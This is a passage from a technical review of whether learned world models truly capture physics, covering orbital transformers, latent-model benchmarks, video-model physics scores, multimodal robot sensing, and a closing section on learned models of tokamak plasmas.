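Vafa and colleagues gave the trained transformer 1 percent of the true force vectors on the planets of our solar system and had it predict the rest, which it did poorly. They then trained it on the sizes of the forces in about 9,000 other systems and used symbolic regression to look for a formula behind its predictions. They did this for five samples of new systems and got five different formulas. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law in all five samples when they applied it to a simple predictor that received the true state.

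In the simulations the planets do not attract each other, and a planet's own mass, m₂, cancels out of its acceleration, F/m₂ = Gm₁/r². Its path therefore contains no information about m₂, so the network could not work out the size of the force from the path alone. The researchers allowed for this in both tests. In the first, they scaled the forces along each orbit so that the largest was 1, which removes both masses and leaves only the effect of position. In the second, they supplied two true forces for every test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motion does reveal the masses, and it did no better.

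The five formulas are weaker evidence than the poor predictions. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions are inaccurate, it may fit errors that vary from sample to sample. The results show that the network did not apply Newton's law, but not that it contained five other laws. Vafa and colleagues say only that it extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample.

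### Learning ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of this failure in how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word with a random initial code, so at the start of training the codes of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that, in the trained network, a linear probe could recover a bin's coordinate with an R² of only 0.86. In the network's internal map, a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. This distortion makes it hard to compute distances, on which the force depends.

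In small experiments with sine waves, the error in the internal map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training points. Doubling the number of bins makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to undo the damage.

Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids this problem, but when the network used its own forecasts as input, small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues reduced these errors by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better forecasts than bins at every training set size they tried.

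Even so, the network did not learn an accurate representation of the forces until the researchers limited how many past positions it was given. The table shows how well linear probes recovered the force and the shape of the ellipse.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

If Δ is a short time step, r the planet's position relative to the sun and M the sun's mass, Newton's laws give approximately

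r(next) = 2r(now) − r(before) + aΔ², with a = −GM r/|r|³.

Suppose GM is 1, Δ is 0.2, and a planet on a circular orbit is at (1, 0), having been at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier. Without gravity it would continue to (1.020, 0.199). The last term adds (−0.040, 0), which gives (0.980, 0.199), the correct position to three decimals. A network given only two positions has to compute something equivalent to this term, but a network given a hundred can instead fit an ellipse and follow the curve.

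The network given a hundred positions also made more accurate forecasts. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise, since it depends on the whole path. An engineer who chose between the networks by forecast error would have picked the one that learned Kepler's description. If a spacecraft then fired its engine, its earlier positions would lie on an ellipse it was no longer following.

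The study shows that weak, general assumptions can change what a network learns, but it leaves some doubt about whether the network uses the force to make its forecasts. Liu and colleagues used linear probes and did not intervene on the latent state to test whether the forecast changed accordingly. They also gave every system the same sun, with GM equal to 1, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass by a factor of ten. Two positions cannot reveal an unknown star's mass, because at least three are needed to show how sharply the path bends. If the mass varied, the designer would have to supply it or allow a longer history, which might lead the network back to fitting ellipses.

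### High reward with poor forecasts

Nobody steers the planets in these studies. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider examined models that do control something, using their standard that a faithful model's predicted latent state must match the one encoded from what really happens. Their measure, latent rollout consistency (LRC), starts from the encoded beginning of a recorded episode. The model then predicts H steps ahead from the recorded actions, without seeing any new observations. If ẑ is the predicted latent state at step H, z the one that the encoder computes from the real observations, and z̄ the average of z over all episodes, the measure is

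LRC(H) = 1 − Σ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖²,

where both sums run over the episodes. Suppose that z is a single number, with values 1, 2 and 3 in three episodes. Predictions of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 have a total squared error of 0.5, against a total variation of 2, so LRC is 0.75. Predicting 2 every time gives zero, and predicting 3, 2 and 1 gives −3. Since an encoder that discards information can score well too, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also used probes to check whether the physical state was still there.

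They tested three models on simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a moving cart, and bringing a two-jointed arm to a target. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and predict rewards. TD-MPC2 also learns from rewards but does not reconstruct its observations. LeWorldModel learns only to predict latent states, and a planner uses it afterwards. The table gives some of the cart-pole results, with LRC in percent. The velocity error is the probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled values.

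| Model and input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward | Velocity error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, physical state | 95.2 | 81.9 | 871 | 2.3 |
| TD-MPC2, physical state | 97.4 | 83.4 | 878 | 1.2 |
| LeWorldModel, physical state | 100.0 | 99.9 | 757 | 0.7 |
| TD-MPC2, one image and true velocities | 79.5 | 5.0 | 865 | 1.8 |
| LeWorldModel, one image and true velocities | 99.3 | 94.4 | 195 | 1.3 |

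TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward from one image and the velocities as from the full state, although its forecasts 30 steps ahead were barely better than predicting the average latent state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that training for reward allows shortcuts, or that the parts of the network that choose actions contain predictive information that the dynamics model lacks. LeWorldModel, by contrast, forecast accurately for 30 steps, but swinging up the pole takes longer than that, and its planner mostly failed.

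Given the physical state, LeWorldModel learned almost exactly how the cart and pole move, and its planner solved the task. Its training objective only rewards accurate forecasts and keeps the latent states spread out, so this result supports the view that accurate prediction brings the correct physics with it. However, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also tested the model after passing the five numbers of the state through fixed mixing layers. LeWorldModel still solved the task with one layer but failed with two or three, even though the layers are invertible and so lose no information.

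Camera images are a much more complicated mixture, and they do not show velocity directly. In most tests, probes recovered positions with errors of 0 to 7 percent, but velocity errors ranged from 3 to 22 percent and were clearly higher for models that worked from images than for those that received the state. On the cart-pole task, all three models' image-based forecasts departed from the real motion within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds.

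Supplying the true velocities along with the images raised TD-MPC2's LRC at ten steps from 29.6 to 80.8 percent and LeWorldModel's from 96.7 to 99.6 percent. But DreamerV3's LRC fell from 63.8 to 37.9 percent, perhaps because its encoder received the velocities but its predictor did not. Missing velocities therefore explain only part of the problem with image inputs.

### Errors that a probe cannot detect

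A separate experiment shows why probes are not enough to test the dynamics. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider controlled the cart-pole with a planner that used the true simulator instead of a learned model. The planner simulated 50 random action sequences, carried out the first action of the best one, then planned again. They then added increasing amounts of noise to the simulated transitions.

The planner still started each plan from the exact state, so a probe on that state scored an R² of 1 at every noise level, while LRC and the reward both fell. The probe tests only whether the current position and velocity can be read from the state, so it cannot detect that the model predicts the wrong next angle for a pole at 0.10 radians.

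When the researchers instead made the transitions exact and put the noise in the encoder, the reward could stay high even when LRC fell sharply. Frequent replanning probably corrects many of the errors. Neither score can therefore replace testing the controller. An engineer who wants to know why a controller works, or whether it would work on another task, needs both scores as well as the reward.

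### Familiar equations under new conditions

Many industrial systems involve fields, such as the temperature at every point of a wall, rather than the few state variables of a pendulum or a planet. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five model designs intended to forecast many kinds of field. They tested four versions of each design, one trained from scratch and three pretrained at different sizes. The tests covered eight kinds of dynamics, from spreading chemical reactions to waves, under 25 combinations of starting pattern and apparent speed, three of which appeared in training.

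The researchers changed the apparent speed by keeping more or fewer frames of the same simulation, which changed the time between frames without changing the equation. Each model received five frames, from which it could in principle infer the speed. For waves, the average error at speeds outside the training range was still about nine times the error under the training conditions, for both slow and fast sequences. A model that had learned the wave equation in a reusable form should have predicted better, at least on the slow sequences, where less changes between frames.

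The average increase in error across all eight dynamics depends heavily on how one calculates it. When Chu and colleagues divided each model's error at unfamiliar speeds by its error under training conditions, the mean ratio was about 4.8 and the median was 1.9. The average error rose from 0.225 to 0.428, less than double. A ratio can be large because the model's original error was tiny, so the mean ratio overstates the typical loss of accuracy.

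Short-term accuracy was also a poor guide to stability. Chu and colleagues divided the average error over ten forecast frames by the error in the first frame. This ratio had a rank correlation of only 0.04 with the first-frame error, so models with an accurate first frame were no more stable than the others. Poseidon, the design with the largest first-frame errors, had the smallest average error growth, about twofold, compared with about ninefold for MORPH. Error growth would matter more than first-frame error for a planner that looks many steps ahead.

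### Realistic films with wrong physics

To test video models, Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 real experiments from three angles. One used a line of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. A model received either the first three seconds or a single frame, usually with a text description, and had to generate the next five seconds. The Physics-IQ score measures how closely the generated video matches the real one in where, when and how much things move, and in its pixels. The researchers filmed every experiment twice and scaled the score so that one real take judged against the other gets 100.

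The best of the eight models tested, which date from 2023 and 2024, scored 29.5. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, scored only 10.0, although its films looked the most realistic. A language model asked to pick the generated film from a pair was right only 55.6 percent of the time with Sora's films, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When Runway Gen 3 continued a film of a burning match entering water, every frame looked good, but the sequence was impossible because a candle appeared from nowhere and the match lit it.

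Sora's videos often cut to another view despite a prompt not to, and these cuts lower its score, so the score doesn't measure physics alone. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and the physics score across the eight models, but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. It is safer to conclude that a video can look convincing and still show impossible events.

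The benchmark also had faults. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), who include two of the benchmark's original creators, found unclear text prompts for 69 of the 198 test films and movement unrelated to the experiment in 59. They rewrote the prompts, removed the irrelevant movement from the scoring, and compared six newer models under the old and new versions. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.46, where 1 would mean the same order. Wan 2.2 fell from first under the old version to third under the new one.

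Better prompts raised the scores of every model except Wan 2.2, so the original scores partly measured how well a model interpreted ambiguous instructions. Removing the irrelevant movement lowered the scores of all six models. These corrections make a lead of a few points weaker evidence that one video model understands physics better than another.

### Are the tests too small, or too strict?

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider accept the objection that most of these systems are toys, and describe their results as controlled counterexamples, not as evidence that all latent world models fail in the same way. A counterexample is still enough to show that a high forecasting score does not guarantee correct physics, and a network can predict orbits with an R² above 0.9999 while getting the forces wrong. These results do not establish how often large models predict accurately but get the physics wrong.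 One large model, GraphCast, kept wind and pressure roughly in balance when researchers edited its cyclone feature, although nobody had written the law relating them into its training.

Another reply is that a controller may not need the full state or accurate long forecasts. TD-MPC2's reward of 865 supports this, as does the planner that worked despite a noisy encoder. This is a good argument when the task is fixed and conditions are familiar. But a model that earned high rewards through a shortcut may be useless when the task changes, as it can in an emergency, and those rewards would not reveal the problem in advance.

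Larger models might also do better. Motamed and colleagues are optimistic that predicting future frames could lead to a much better understanding of physics, though they leave open whether scaling alone will be enough. In Chu and colleagues' tests, the largest pretrained version was the best of the three sizes in 23 of 40 combinations of design and dynamics, but accuracy improved with every increase in size in only 18. In 15 of the 40, the pretrained model did worse than a model of the same size without pretraining. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading language models of 2025 ten force values from each of five orbits and asked them to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, but the researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, and newer models may well do better.

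Training choices probably matter more than size alone. Liu and colleagues obtained the force without giving the network any information about gravity, and LeWorldModel learned the cart-pole almost perfectly from well-chosen inputs. Accurate prediction can evidently lead to correct physics, but a designer may not know in advance under which conditions it will.

### What the five positions gain and lose

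This evidence most strongly supports *building physics into the model*, especially in its weaker forms. Limiting a network to two past positions resembles the second-order structure that accounted for most of the accuracy of Hamiltonian networks. Both restrict how the state may change without prescribing the force. But such a restriction can remove information the model needs, as it would if the star's mass were unknown.

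Velocity is an obvious candidate for anyone who wants to *tie variables to named quantities*, since models that work from images represent it poorly. But tying a variable to velocity solves only part of the problem. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider supplied true velocities, probes could recover them almost perfectly, yet LeWorldModel's reward on the cart-pole rose only from 151 to 178.

Engineers who *train freely and inspect afterwards* cannot assume that a low forecast error makes close inspection unnecessary. Inspection becomes more important, and it has to cover the model's transitions as well as its latent state at single moments. To check the transitions, an engineer would need to run the model forward under recorded actions and compare the result with what happened, ideally in conditions that training did not cover.

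*Leaving the model opaque* looks more reasonable for the controller than for its guard. TD-MPC2 controlled the cart-pole well even though its long forecasts were poor. But if a latent safety filter's predictor is wrong after half a second, the filter may approve an action whose consequences appear after one second. A guard with its own sensor does not have this weakness.

One argument for readable equations is that Newton's law needs no retraining when the spacing between observations changes. The case for extracting an equation from a trained network is weaker. Vafa and colleagues' symbolic regression recovered the correct law from a predictor that already had the true state, but from the transformer it produced five short, readable formulas that were all wrong. An engineer who did not already know the law could not have found it among them.

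## Whether more sensors help, and whether the model uses what can be read from it

Models that work from camera images often represent velocity poorly, and an ordinary image does not show force or temperature. The obvious remedy is to add a sensor for the missing quantity. In *Learning Physical Interaction*, a survey of robots with touch and force sensors, Shan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot's hand may hide an object from the camera just when success depends on how hard the robot presses. In Kim and colleagues' wax and rice experiments, infrared and touch sensors supplied information that the colour camera missed.

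Adding sensors does not guarantee that a network will represent the physics behind their readings. A model also may not rely on a quantity even when a probe can decode it. Researchers found both problems in a simulation simple enough for them to check each step.

### Identical objects with different physics

*What Can Latent World Models Know?*, published in July 2026, introduced this simulation, called PokeWorld. A round finger pushes a round object across a flat arena. The object's mass m, drag γ and stiffness k change from one episode to the next, but it always looks the same. If v is the object's velocity and F the force from the finger, then

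dv/dt = F/m − γv, with F ≈ k d^1.5 during contact and F = 0 otherwise.

Here d is how far the finger presses into the object. (The simulator also adds some damping to the contact.)

Each parameter shows up in a different part of the data. *Drag* is visible when the object glides freely. Its speed halves in 1.4 time units if γ is 0.5, and in 0.17 if γ is 4. Finding the *mass* takes both touch and vision, because mass is the ratio of force to acceleration. *Stiffness* is the hardest to detect. In a steady push the speed is constant, so the force F = γmv does not depend on the stiffness k. A stiffer object only reduces how far the finger presses in. In a collision, raising k from 500 to 6,000 makes the peak force about 2.7 times as high, ignoring damping, so the touch sensor has to record the peak within each time step. When the researchers averaged the force over the step instead, they could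 no longer recover the stiffness even from the raw data.

They measured three things for each parameter:

1. *Recovery from the raw data.* They trained a separate network, with the true values as labels, to compute the parameter from 16 steps of sensor readings. Its R² is a lower limit on what the readings reveal.
2. *Readout from the latent state.* They froze the world model and trained a probe on its latent state.
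3. *Dependence of the forecasts.* They gave the model the same planned action for many objects and checked whether its forecasts changed with the parameter as the simulator's outcomes did.

### A sensor that the model ignored

With more sensors, mass and stiffness could be estimated more accurately. During contact, estimates from the object's motion in the images and the finger's commands had an R² of 0.41 for mass and about zero for stiffness. Adding touch and the finger's own motion raised the R² to 0.71 for mass and 0.78 for stiffness.

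The world models did not automatically keep this information. All of them were trained to predict their next latent state, and some were also trained to forecast sensor readings. The table gives the R² of nonlinear probes during contact, averaged over three training runs.

| Input | Readings the model had to forecast | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | None | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
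| Images, touch, finger motion | None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Images | Finger motion | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Images | Touch | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Images | Touch, finger motion | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Images, touch, finger motion | Touch, finger motion | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Recovery from all the raw data | | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

Giving the model touch as an input made no difference to how well stiffness could be decoded. Training it to forecast touch made stiffness decodable, with linear probes scoring between 0.43 and 0.50, even when the model received only images. A JEPA is trained to predict its own encoder's next output, so if the encoder discards touch, touch also disappears from the target and the loss does not penalize the omission. The loss term that prevents collapse only requires the latent states to be spread out, and information other than touch can satisfy it. The model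 cannot accurately forecast the actual contact force without some estimate of stiffness.

The image-only models also show why a recovery score is only a lower limit. They reached 0.42, although the reference network had recovered no stiffness information from the object's motion. The images also show the finger, whose position the reference network had not received, so it probably missed evidence in the finger's position.

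Forecasting touch helped only to the extent that the training data and loss emphasised contact. Training the full model on data with few contacts reduced the stiffness score from 0.50 to 0.05. Keeping the data but leaving the contact frames out of the touch loss reduced it to zero.

Models can also fail to represent things that their inputs clearly show. An image-only model that predicted one step ahead hardly represented the object's position, with an R² of 0.04. An object barely moves in one step, so leaving out its position adds almost nothing to the prediction error. Over 16 steps a push can move it a long way, and adding forecasts 4 and 16 steps ahead raised the R² to 0.89. Velocity also became easier to read from the model's representation.

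This affected control. With the same planner, the full model brought the object to a target region in 57 percent of episodes, compared with 20 percent for the model that did not represent the object. But models that represented the object's position did about equally well with or without stiffness, because the task did not depend on it.

### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

For the third measurement, the researchers compared how steeply the forecast and the true outcome change with a parameter:

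slope ratio = (change in the forecast per unit of the parameter) / (change in the true outcome per unit of the parameter).

Suppose a heavier object travels 0.10 less far under the same push, but the model forecasts a difference of only 0.02. The slope ratio is then 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. A ratio of 1 is correct, a ratio of 0 means the forecast does not change with the parameter, and a negative ratio means it changes in the wrong direction.

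The most surprising result was that probes could hardly read drag during contact, yet forecasts of free glides followed it almost perfectly, with a slope ratio of 1.04. This is probably because the model can forecast a glide without computing the drag. If the speed falls from 1.00 to 0.90 in one step, it will be 0.81 after the next. Extrapolating linearly from the first two speeds gives 2 × 0.90 − 1.00 = 0.80, which is nearly right and responds to drag because the two speeds do. To get the drag γ itself, a probe would have to divide one speed by the other and take a logarithm.

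A model trained to make drag readable did worse on this test, and its glide forecasts moved in the wrong direction as drag changed. An engineer choosing between these models by probe score would have picked the wrong one. A correct slope does not guarantee accuracy either. In an earlier version of the study, the model's glide forecasts were less accurate than those of an estimator that assumed the median drag for every object.

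Other tests covered pushes, impacts and the moment when the finger releases a moving object. The next table compares an ordinary model with one also trained to output the true parameters. The probe scores and the forecasts use the same starting points.

| Parameter | Probe R², ordinary | Probe R², trained on labels | Slope ratio, ordinary | Slope ratio, trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
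| Drag | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Stiffness | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Labels can make a quantity easier to read from the model's representation and also make the model use it more, but the increase in use is not reliable. Both increased for mass, while for drag the probe score improved but the forecasts after release still did not depend on drag. Even for mass, the model did not forecast the effect of a push more accurately, and the relative error went from 0.85 to 0.97.

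The researchers then tested what limited the mass forecasts. They froze a model whose latent state gave the mass with an R² of 0.51 and trained two kinds of output network on it. The first learned to predict future latent states, and the second learned to predict the difference between pushing an object and leaving it alone, which the simulator can supply by replaying the same moment twice. The slope ratio for mass was 0.18 with the first target and 0.60 with the second, and the typical error fell from 0.088 to 0.065. Giving the first kind of network the true parameters raised its slope ratio to 0.45 but left its error at 0.087. The choice of prediction target therefore limited the forecasts much more than missing information about the object did.

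In a model whose latent state contained little information about mass, predicting the difference reduced the error just as much, to 0.066, but the slope ratio stayed at 0.06. So a forecast can improve a lot for reasons unrelated to the parameter an engineer cares about. The results from PSG-JEPA and JEPA-x are consistent with this, since their gains in control came mainly from learning how things move. Whether a model uses a feature can also depend on the output, since one output of the neutrino model used features that another ignored.

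### The same test on real robots

PokeWorld is a toy, and its models have only about five million weights, so the researchers repeated part of the work on RH20T, a collection of recordings from real robot arms. For one arm, they trained on 2,947 episodes and tested on 12 held-out tasks. The table shows how well probes read the current force on the arm and the force 0.4 seconds later.

| Model | Present force (R²) | Force 0.4 s later (R²) |
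|---|---|---|
| Camera only | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Camera only, forecasts force and arm position | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Receives force and arm position, forecasts neither | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Receives and forecasts both | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Untrained copy that receives both | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Network trained directly on the raw readings | not reported | 0.46 |
| Assuming the force will not change | not applicable | 0.31 |

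A model that received the force reading but did not have to forecast it did not retain the reading. An untrained network with random weights preserved far more of it, so training had made the sensor less useful.

The full model's score of 0.88 is less impressive given that its untrained copy scored 0.91. Forecasting the force is harder. On that task, the full model beat both its untrained copy and a forecast of no change, but it did no better than a network trained directly on the raw readings. More data raised the full model's score from 0.40 to 0.47, while the models that lacked either the input or the forecast stayed below zero.

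This supports the finding about inputs and targets on real hardware. It cannot confirm the results on the objects' mass, drag or stiffness, because RH20T does not record those properties.

### Whether two sensors describe the same object

If audio and vibration both reflect a surface's roughness, a good representation should support similar conclusions from either. Similar latent states are weak evidence of this, because two encoders could produce them by always encoding an average surface. *Beyond Multimodal Alignment* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, August 2026), by the same team as PokeWorld, compared predictions instead of latent states.

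Researchers used recordings of a machine that scraped 118 surfaces at different speeds, directions and pressures. They used 80 of the surfaces to build a shared model that describes any surface by three numbers and predicts its vibration in a given scan. They then fitted separate mappings from audio and from acceleration to those three numbers. For 19 new surfaces, each sensor's mapping received six or seven scans, and the two sensors had no scan conditions in common. The shared model used the resulting numbers to predict the vibration in 67 other scans.

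The average squared distance between the two sensors' predictions was 0.52 when both signals came from the same surface and 2.31 when the researchers paired one surface's audio with another's acceleration. The distance to a prediction for the average surface was 1.11, so the predictions did not agree merely because both were close to the average. For all 19 surfaces, the matching pair was closer than the mean of the mismatched pairs.

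The audio and acceleration mappings agreed with each other better than they predicted the surfaces. Compared with always predicting the average surface, audio reduced the squared error by only 14 to 17 percent and acceleration by about 31 percent. Acceleration had an advantage because the target was also an acceleration signal. The mappings agreed because both had been trained to produce the same three numbers for the training surfaces. The experiment shows that two sensors can support one physical description when a designer trains their mappings to produce it.

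Tan and colleagues also simulated a spring for which no single sensor captured every property. Its vibration after a small release reveals stiffness and damping. A slow loading test reveals stiffness and the force at which the spring bends permanently. The error in predicting later motion, relative to a prediction made without information about the particular spring, was 0.55 with the release, 0.41 with the loading test and 0.32 with both. Extra sensors help when each supplies information the others lack and the model has to predict a response that depends on that information.

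Identifying the object still did not ensure that a network learned how actions combine. A network that predicted the outcome of a whole sequence of pushes fitted familiar sequences best, with an error of 0.004, compared with 0.100 for a network that predicted step by step. When the pushes came in a new order, its error rose to 0.84, while the step-by-step network's error was 0.007.

### When one sensor crowds out another

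A model may learn to rely on some sensors more than others, even when all of them carry useful information. *Learning When to See and When to Feel* (2026) uses the term modality collapse for robots that rely too much on detailed images and ignore rare but critical force signals. A network can also rely too much on the simpler signal. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* that robots given both camera images and the position of their own gripper performed 15.8 percent worse than robots given images alone.

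To find out when the problem arose, they had an image-only controller assemble parts in simulation, but let the controller with both inputs take over for ten time steps. The swap did little harm while the arm was moving steadily, but performance dropped noticeably when the arm had to locate the base or fit the parts together, which both depend on seeing where things are.

The cause is easiest to see if the controller adds a contribution s from the gripper's position to a contribution v from the image, and learns to match a demonstrated action a. The loss is (s + v − a)², and its slope with respect to v is

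2(s + v − a).

If a = 1 and v = 0 at the start of training, the slope is −2 without the gripper signal. If the gripper's position already yields s = 0.9, the slope is only −0.2, so the image encoder gets a tenth of the training signal. In demonstrations, the gripper's position often predicts the next action well. When the target object is somewhere else, it no longer does, and the image encoder has not learned enough to compensate.

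Lu and colleagues reduce the updates to the gripper's encoder when the motion is probably changing, and report that the resulting controllers outperform image-only ones. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) proposes another cause, in which noise from one modality and useful features from another end up in the same neurons, so the network suppresses the noisy modality's useful features along with its noise. Removing the dominant sensor does not reliably solve the problem. In *ForceFlow* (2026), the effect of cutting off vision once the robot touched an object depended on the task, because images keep the hand from drifting while force feedback regulates the pressure.

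### When a camera drops out

Relying on one sensor becomes dangerous when that sensor fails. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that robots trained on demonstrations are usually designed as if every sensor will stay available, and that even methods designed for robustness recover little performance after a complete camera failure.

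Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) tested this on a real two-armed robot in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*. The controller received images, motor currents and a written instruction, and planned a short series of movements at a time. They blanked all the images for a random 10 percent of these plans. At that rate, a task with 20 plans would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one blind plan, meaning one made without images. Successes fell from 14 out of 30 to 2 out of 30. When a blind plan took over, the commanded position jumped about three times as far as at an ordinary change of plan.

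The remedy measures how much of the network's attention goes to each modality and, during training, often deletes the one that gets the most. The controller trained this way succeeded 15 times out of 30 both with and without interruptions. A version trained by deleting modalities at random succeeded 4 times out of 30 with all its sensors working.

The overall improvement under interruptions is large, but each task had only five trials, and results varied a lot between tasks. The new controller never closed a zipper, while the original closed it in three of five trials. The random version also lacked a second term that spreads attention evenly, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of choosing which modality to delete. Attention is also an imperfect measure of reliance. Shikada and colleagues point out that their network mixes image and language information before they measure attention.

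Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, cut off cameras partway through 18 simulated kitchen tasks and scored only scenes that the robot could complete with every camera working. Losing the wrist camera could hurt performance more than losing both cameras with a wider view, so the number of remaining sensors is a poor guide to how well the robot can cope.

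Jiang and colleagues train the controller to work with missing views and sometimes replace a missing view with a predicted image. If the wide cameras fail, a world model predicts both their images and the wrist camera's. The system compares the predicted wrist image with the real one and stops using the predictions for the rest of the task if they differ too much. This check is sensible but indirect, because the wrist image could match even when the model is wrong about an object that only the missing cameras would have shown.

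### When two sensors disagree

A failed sensor that reports its own failure is the easy case. A fogged lens or a drifting thermometer keeps delivering readings. The standard way to combine two independent readings x₁ and x₂ with variances σ₁² and σ₂² is

estimate = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

variance = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

People combine sight with touch, and sight with sound, in roughly this way, according to studies cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) argues that neural networks instead weight each modality by how well it predicted the training target. If a camera was always clear in training, the network may keep relying on it after the lens fogs up.

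The formula has a weakness, because the variance does not depend on whether the readings agree. Suppose two thermometers, each with a standard deviation of 1 degree, read 300 and 320. The combined estimate is 310 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which is smaller than either thermometer's, even though the estimate is 10 degrees from both readings. The 20-degree gap is 14 times the standard deviation expected for a difference between two working thermometers, so a separate check on the gap would catch the fault.

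Tan and colleagues use a learned version of this rule to combine their sensors. When they replaced one spring's readings with those of another spring of the same stiffness, the error rose from 0.32 to 0.84, much higher than with either correct sensor alone.

Many learned systems detect disagreement between modalities and respond by changing how much weight each one gets, declining to answer or passing the case to another component. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* notes that they generally do this internally, without showing the user the conflict. *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) offers a way to test the weighting by corrupting one modality in each example and counting how often the model gives the clean one more credibility. The test only works if the model reports a credibility for each modality, and most controllers do not.

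### What to measure before trusting a fused model

Suppose developers add a flow meter to a controller that watches a cooling loop through an infrared camera, hoping the model will learn how well the pump is working. They should first train a separate network to estimate the pump's efficiency from the raw data. If that fails, the readings may be too slow or too heavily averaged, or the recordings may never show the pump under load. Retraining the world model would not fix any of these problems.

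If efficiency is recoverable, the developers can probe the latent state for it and compare the score with an untrained copy's. A lower score than the copy's would mean that training has discarded the information, and the next step would be to make the model forecast the flow. To find out whether the model uses the efficiency, they need to run the same valve command on simulated pumps of different efficiency and compare the forecast temperatures with the simulated ones, checking both the slope and the error. For a controller, the difference between the forecasts for two commands matters more than either forecast alone.

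Developers should test sensor failures in the full control loop by cutting off each sensor at different stages of an operation, including startup and shutdown. They should also give the model flow readings from a different pump while keeping the images unchanged. The model should then become less certain, or at least raise an alarm. If it confidently estimates a temperature between those implied by the images and the flow readings, it would be safer to wire the flow meter to an independent guard.

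## What learned models of fusion plasmas have shown on real machines

Fusion experiments have dozens of sensors but an incomplete theory, and mistakes can have serious consequences. A *tokamak* is a doughnut-shaped vacuum vessel in which strong magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its nuclei. No single instrument, or *diagnostic*, measures the plasma's whole state. Small coils inside the vessel, called Mirnov coils, measure magnetic fluctuations up to two million times a second. An interferometer measures the density summed along a line through the plasma, and microwaves emitted by the electrons reveal their temperature. Thomson scattering, in which laser light bounces off the electrons, gives density and temperature at many points, but much less often. A *disruption* is a rapid loss of control in which the plasma releases its heat and electromagnetic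 energy onto the vessel. The forces grow with the plasma current and the magnetic field, so a disruption that a small research machine survives could badly damage a power plant.

Neural networks have already controlled plasmas in real machines. In 2022, researchers used reinforcement learning to control the magnetic coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. In 2024, another group used it on DIII-D, a larger machine in San Diego, to avoid an instability in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect. More recent work has focused on learned models of the plasma. Some of these models include physics through balance equations, a separate simulator, or the choice of input quantities, while others include none.

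### Planning the end of a pulse

Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, studied the *rampdown*, the last phase of a pulse, in which operators reduce the current and heating. A lower current makes a disruption less harmful, but reducing it can also cause one. One danger sign is the Greenwald fraction,

f = nπa²/I,

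where n is the density in units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, a is the plasma's minor radius in metres (half the thickness of the ring), and I is the current in millions of amperes. Plasmas tend to become unstable as f approaches 1. With a density of 0.8, a radius of 0.21 metres and a current of 0.14, f is 0.79. If the current falls to 0.10 before the density has had time to drop, f rises to 1.11.

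The model builds physics into its structure through an energy balance:

dW/dt = −W/τ + I²N₁ − nVN₂ + P.

Here W is the stored energy, V the plasma's volume and P the external heating power. The first term is the rate at which energy leaks out, which depends on the confinement time τ. The networks N₁ and N₂ supply the unknown factors in the heating by the current and the loss by radiation. For τ, the researchers refitted the kind of power law that fusion physicists usually fit to experiments and multiplied it by a network's correction, which must lie between 0.75 and 1.25. If the plasma holds 12 kilojoules and the power law gives 10 milliseconds, the leak is 1.2 megawatts before the correction and between 0.96 and 1.6 megawatts after it.

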